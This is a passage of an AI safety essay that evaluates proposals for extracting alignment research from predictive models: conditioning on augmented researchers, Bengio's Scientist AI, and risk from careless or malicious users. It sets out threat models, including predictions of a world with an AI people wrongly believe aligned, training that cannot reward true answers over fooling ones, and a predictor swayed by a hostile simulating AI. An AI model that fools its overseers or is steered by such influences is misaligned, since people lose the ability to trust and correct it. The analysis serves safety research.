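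How well this works depends on the model's prior probability that the technique works. Suppose developers would announce success 90% of the time if the technique worked and, because they can be mistaken, 30% of the time if it didn't. If the model initially gives the technique a 30% chance of working, the announcement raises that to 56%. An initial 1% chance rises only to 3%, so the predicted world almost certainly contains an AI that people wrongly believe to be aligned. Self-fulfilling predictions would also be a problem, even if the AI were friendly.

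Predicting the work of augmented people would raise the limit while still relying on human authors. Hubinger and colleagues include augmented people among those a user may predict, but say little about how to do this. One possibility is to predict a world with whole brain emulation. If emulated researchers ran a hundred times faster than ordinary ones, they could do 500 years of serial work in five years.

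No emulated or genetically enhanced researchers exist, so the condition would have to include a major technological breakthrough, which makes it less probable. A society with enough computing power to emulate brains could probably build advanced AI too. The model also has no text by such researchers to learn from, so it would have to extrapolate how a much more capable mind thinks. Any examples it does have of unusually capable authors may be AI systems.

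### Predicting causes instead of human text

Another approach is to stop predicting what people would write. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give probabilities for the answers. The system would not pursue goals of its own.

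The difference between a predictor and a system that models causes is clearest where people are wrong. A good predictor of physics papers from 1880 would repeat the physicists' belief in the aether. A system that models causes could treat the papers as evidence of what physicists believed and estimate separately whether the aether exists. Its answers would therefore not be limited to the level of any human author.

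The main objection is that nobody can easily check whether such a system answers the question it was asked. As in the problem of the diamond in the vault, if a thief has fooled every observer, the people training the system can't reward the true answer over the one they believe. Hubinger and colleagues developed their proposal specifically for the case where this problem remains unsolved.

A broad search for explanations may carry a further risk. Hubinger and colleagues worry about predictors that consider every possible source of their data, because one possible source is a simulation run by a hostile AI. A predictor that gave this possibility enough weight might output whatever it expects that AI to show it next. The researchers would prefer a model that assumes its data came from ordinary physical sources, such as particular websites, but they don't know how to ensure that training produces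 one. Any system that generates its own theories about where data comes from would need some protection against the same mistake.

### Less careful users of the same model

A user who accepts the limit controls only their own requests. Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a new condition costs almost nothing, so anyone with access to the model can ask for more than is safe. A curious employee might ask about their great-grandchildren or share prices on the day they plan to retire, and either request could lead the model to predict a future decades away in which AI is widespread. Malicious users might ask for weapon designs from a world in which a war had delayed AI.

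Suppose ten organisations have equally capable predictors, and each independently has a 5% chance per year of making a fatal request. The total risk that at least one does so is about 40% a year. If one organisation becomes perfectly careful, the total falls only to 37%. Its caution is still worthwhile, but most of the danger comes from the other nine.

Access to stronger systems is likely to spread. OpenAI wrote in October that it was working on releasing the model behind its mathematical results, and Aaronson expects such abilities to soon reach anyone with a chatbot subscription. A careful user may therefore have only a short time for human-level research to make a difference. This is another reason to ask for better tests of dangerous behaviour before asking for a theory that takes years to check.
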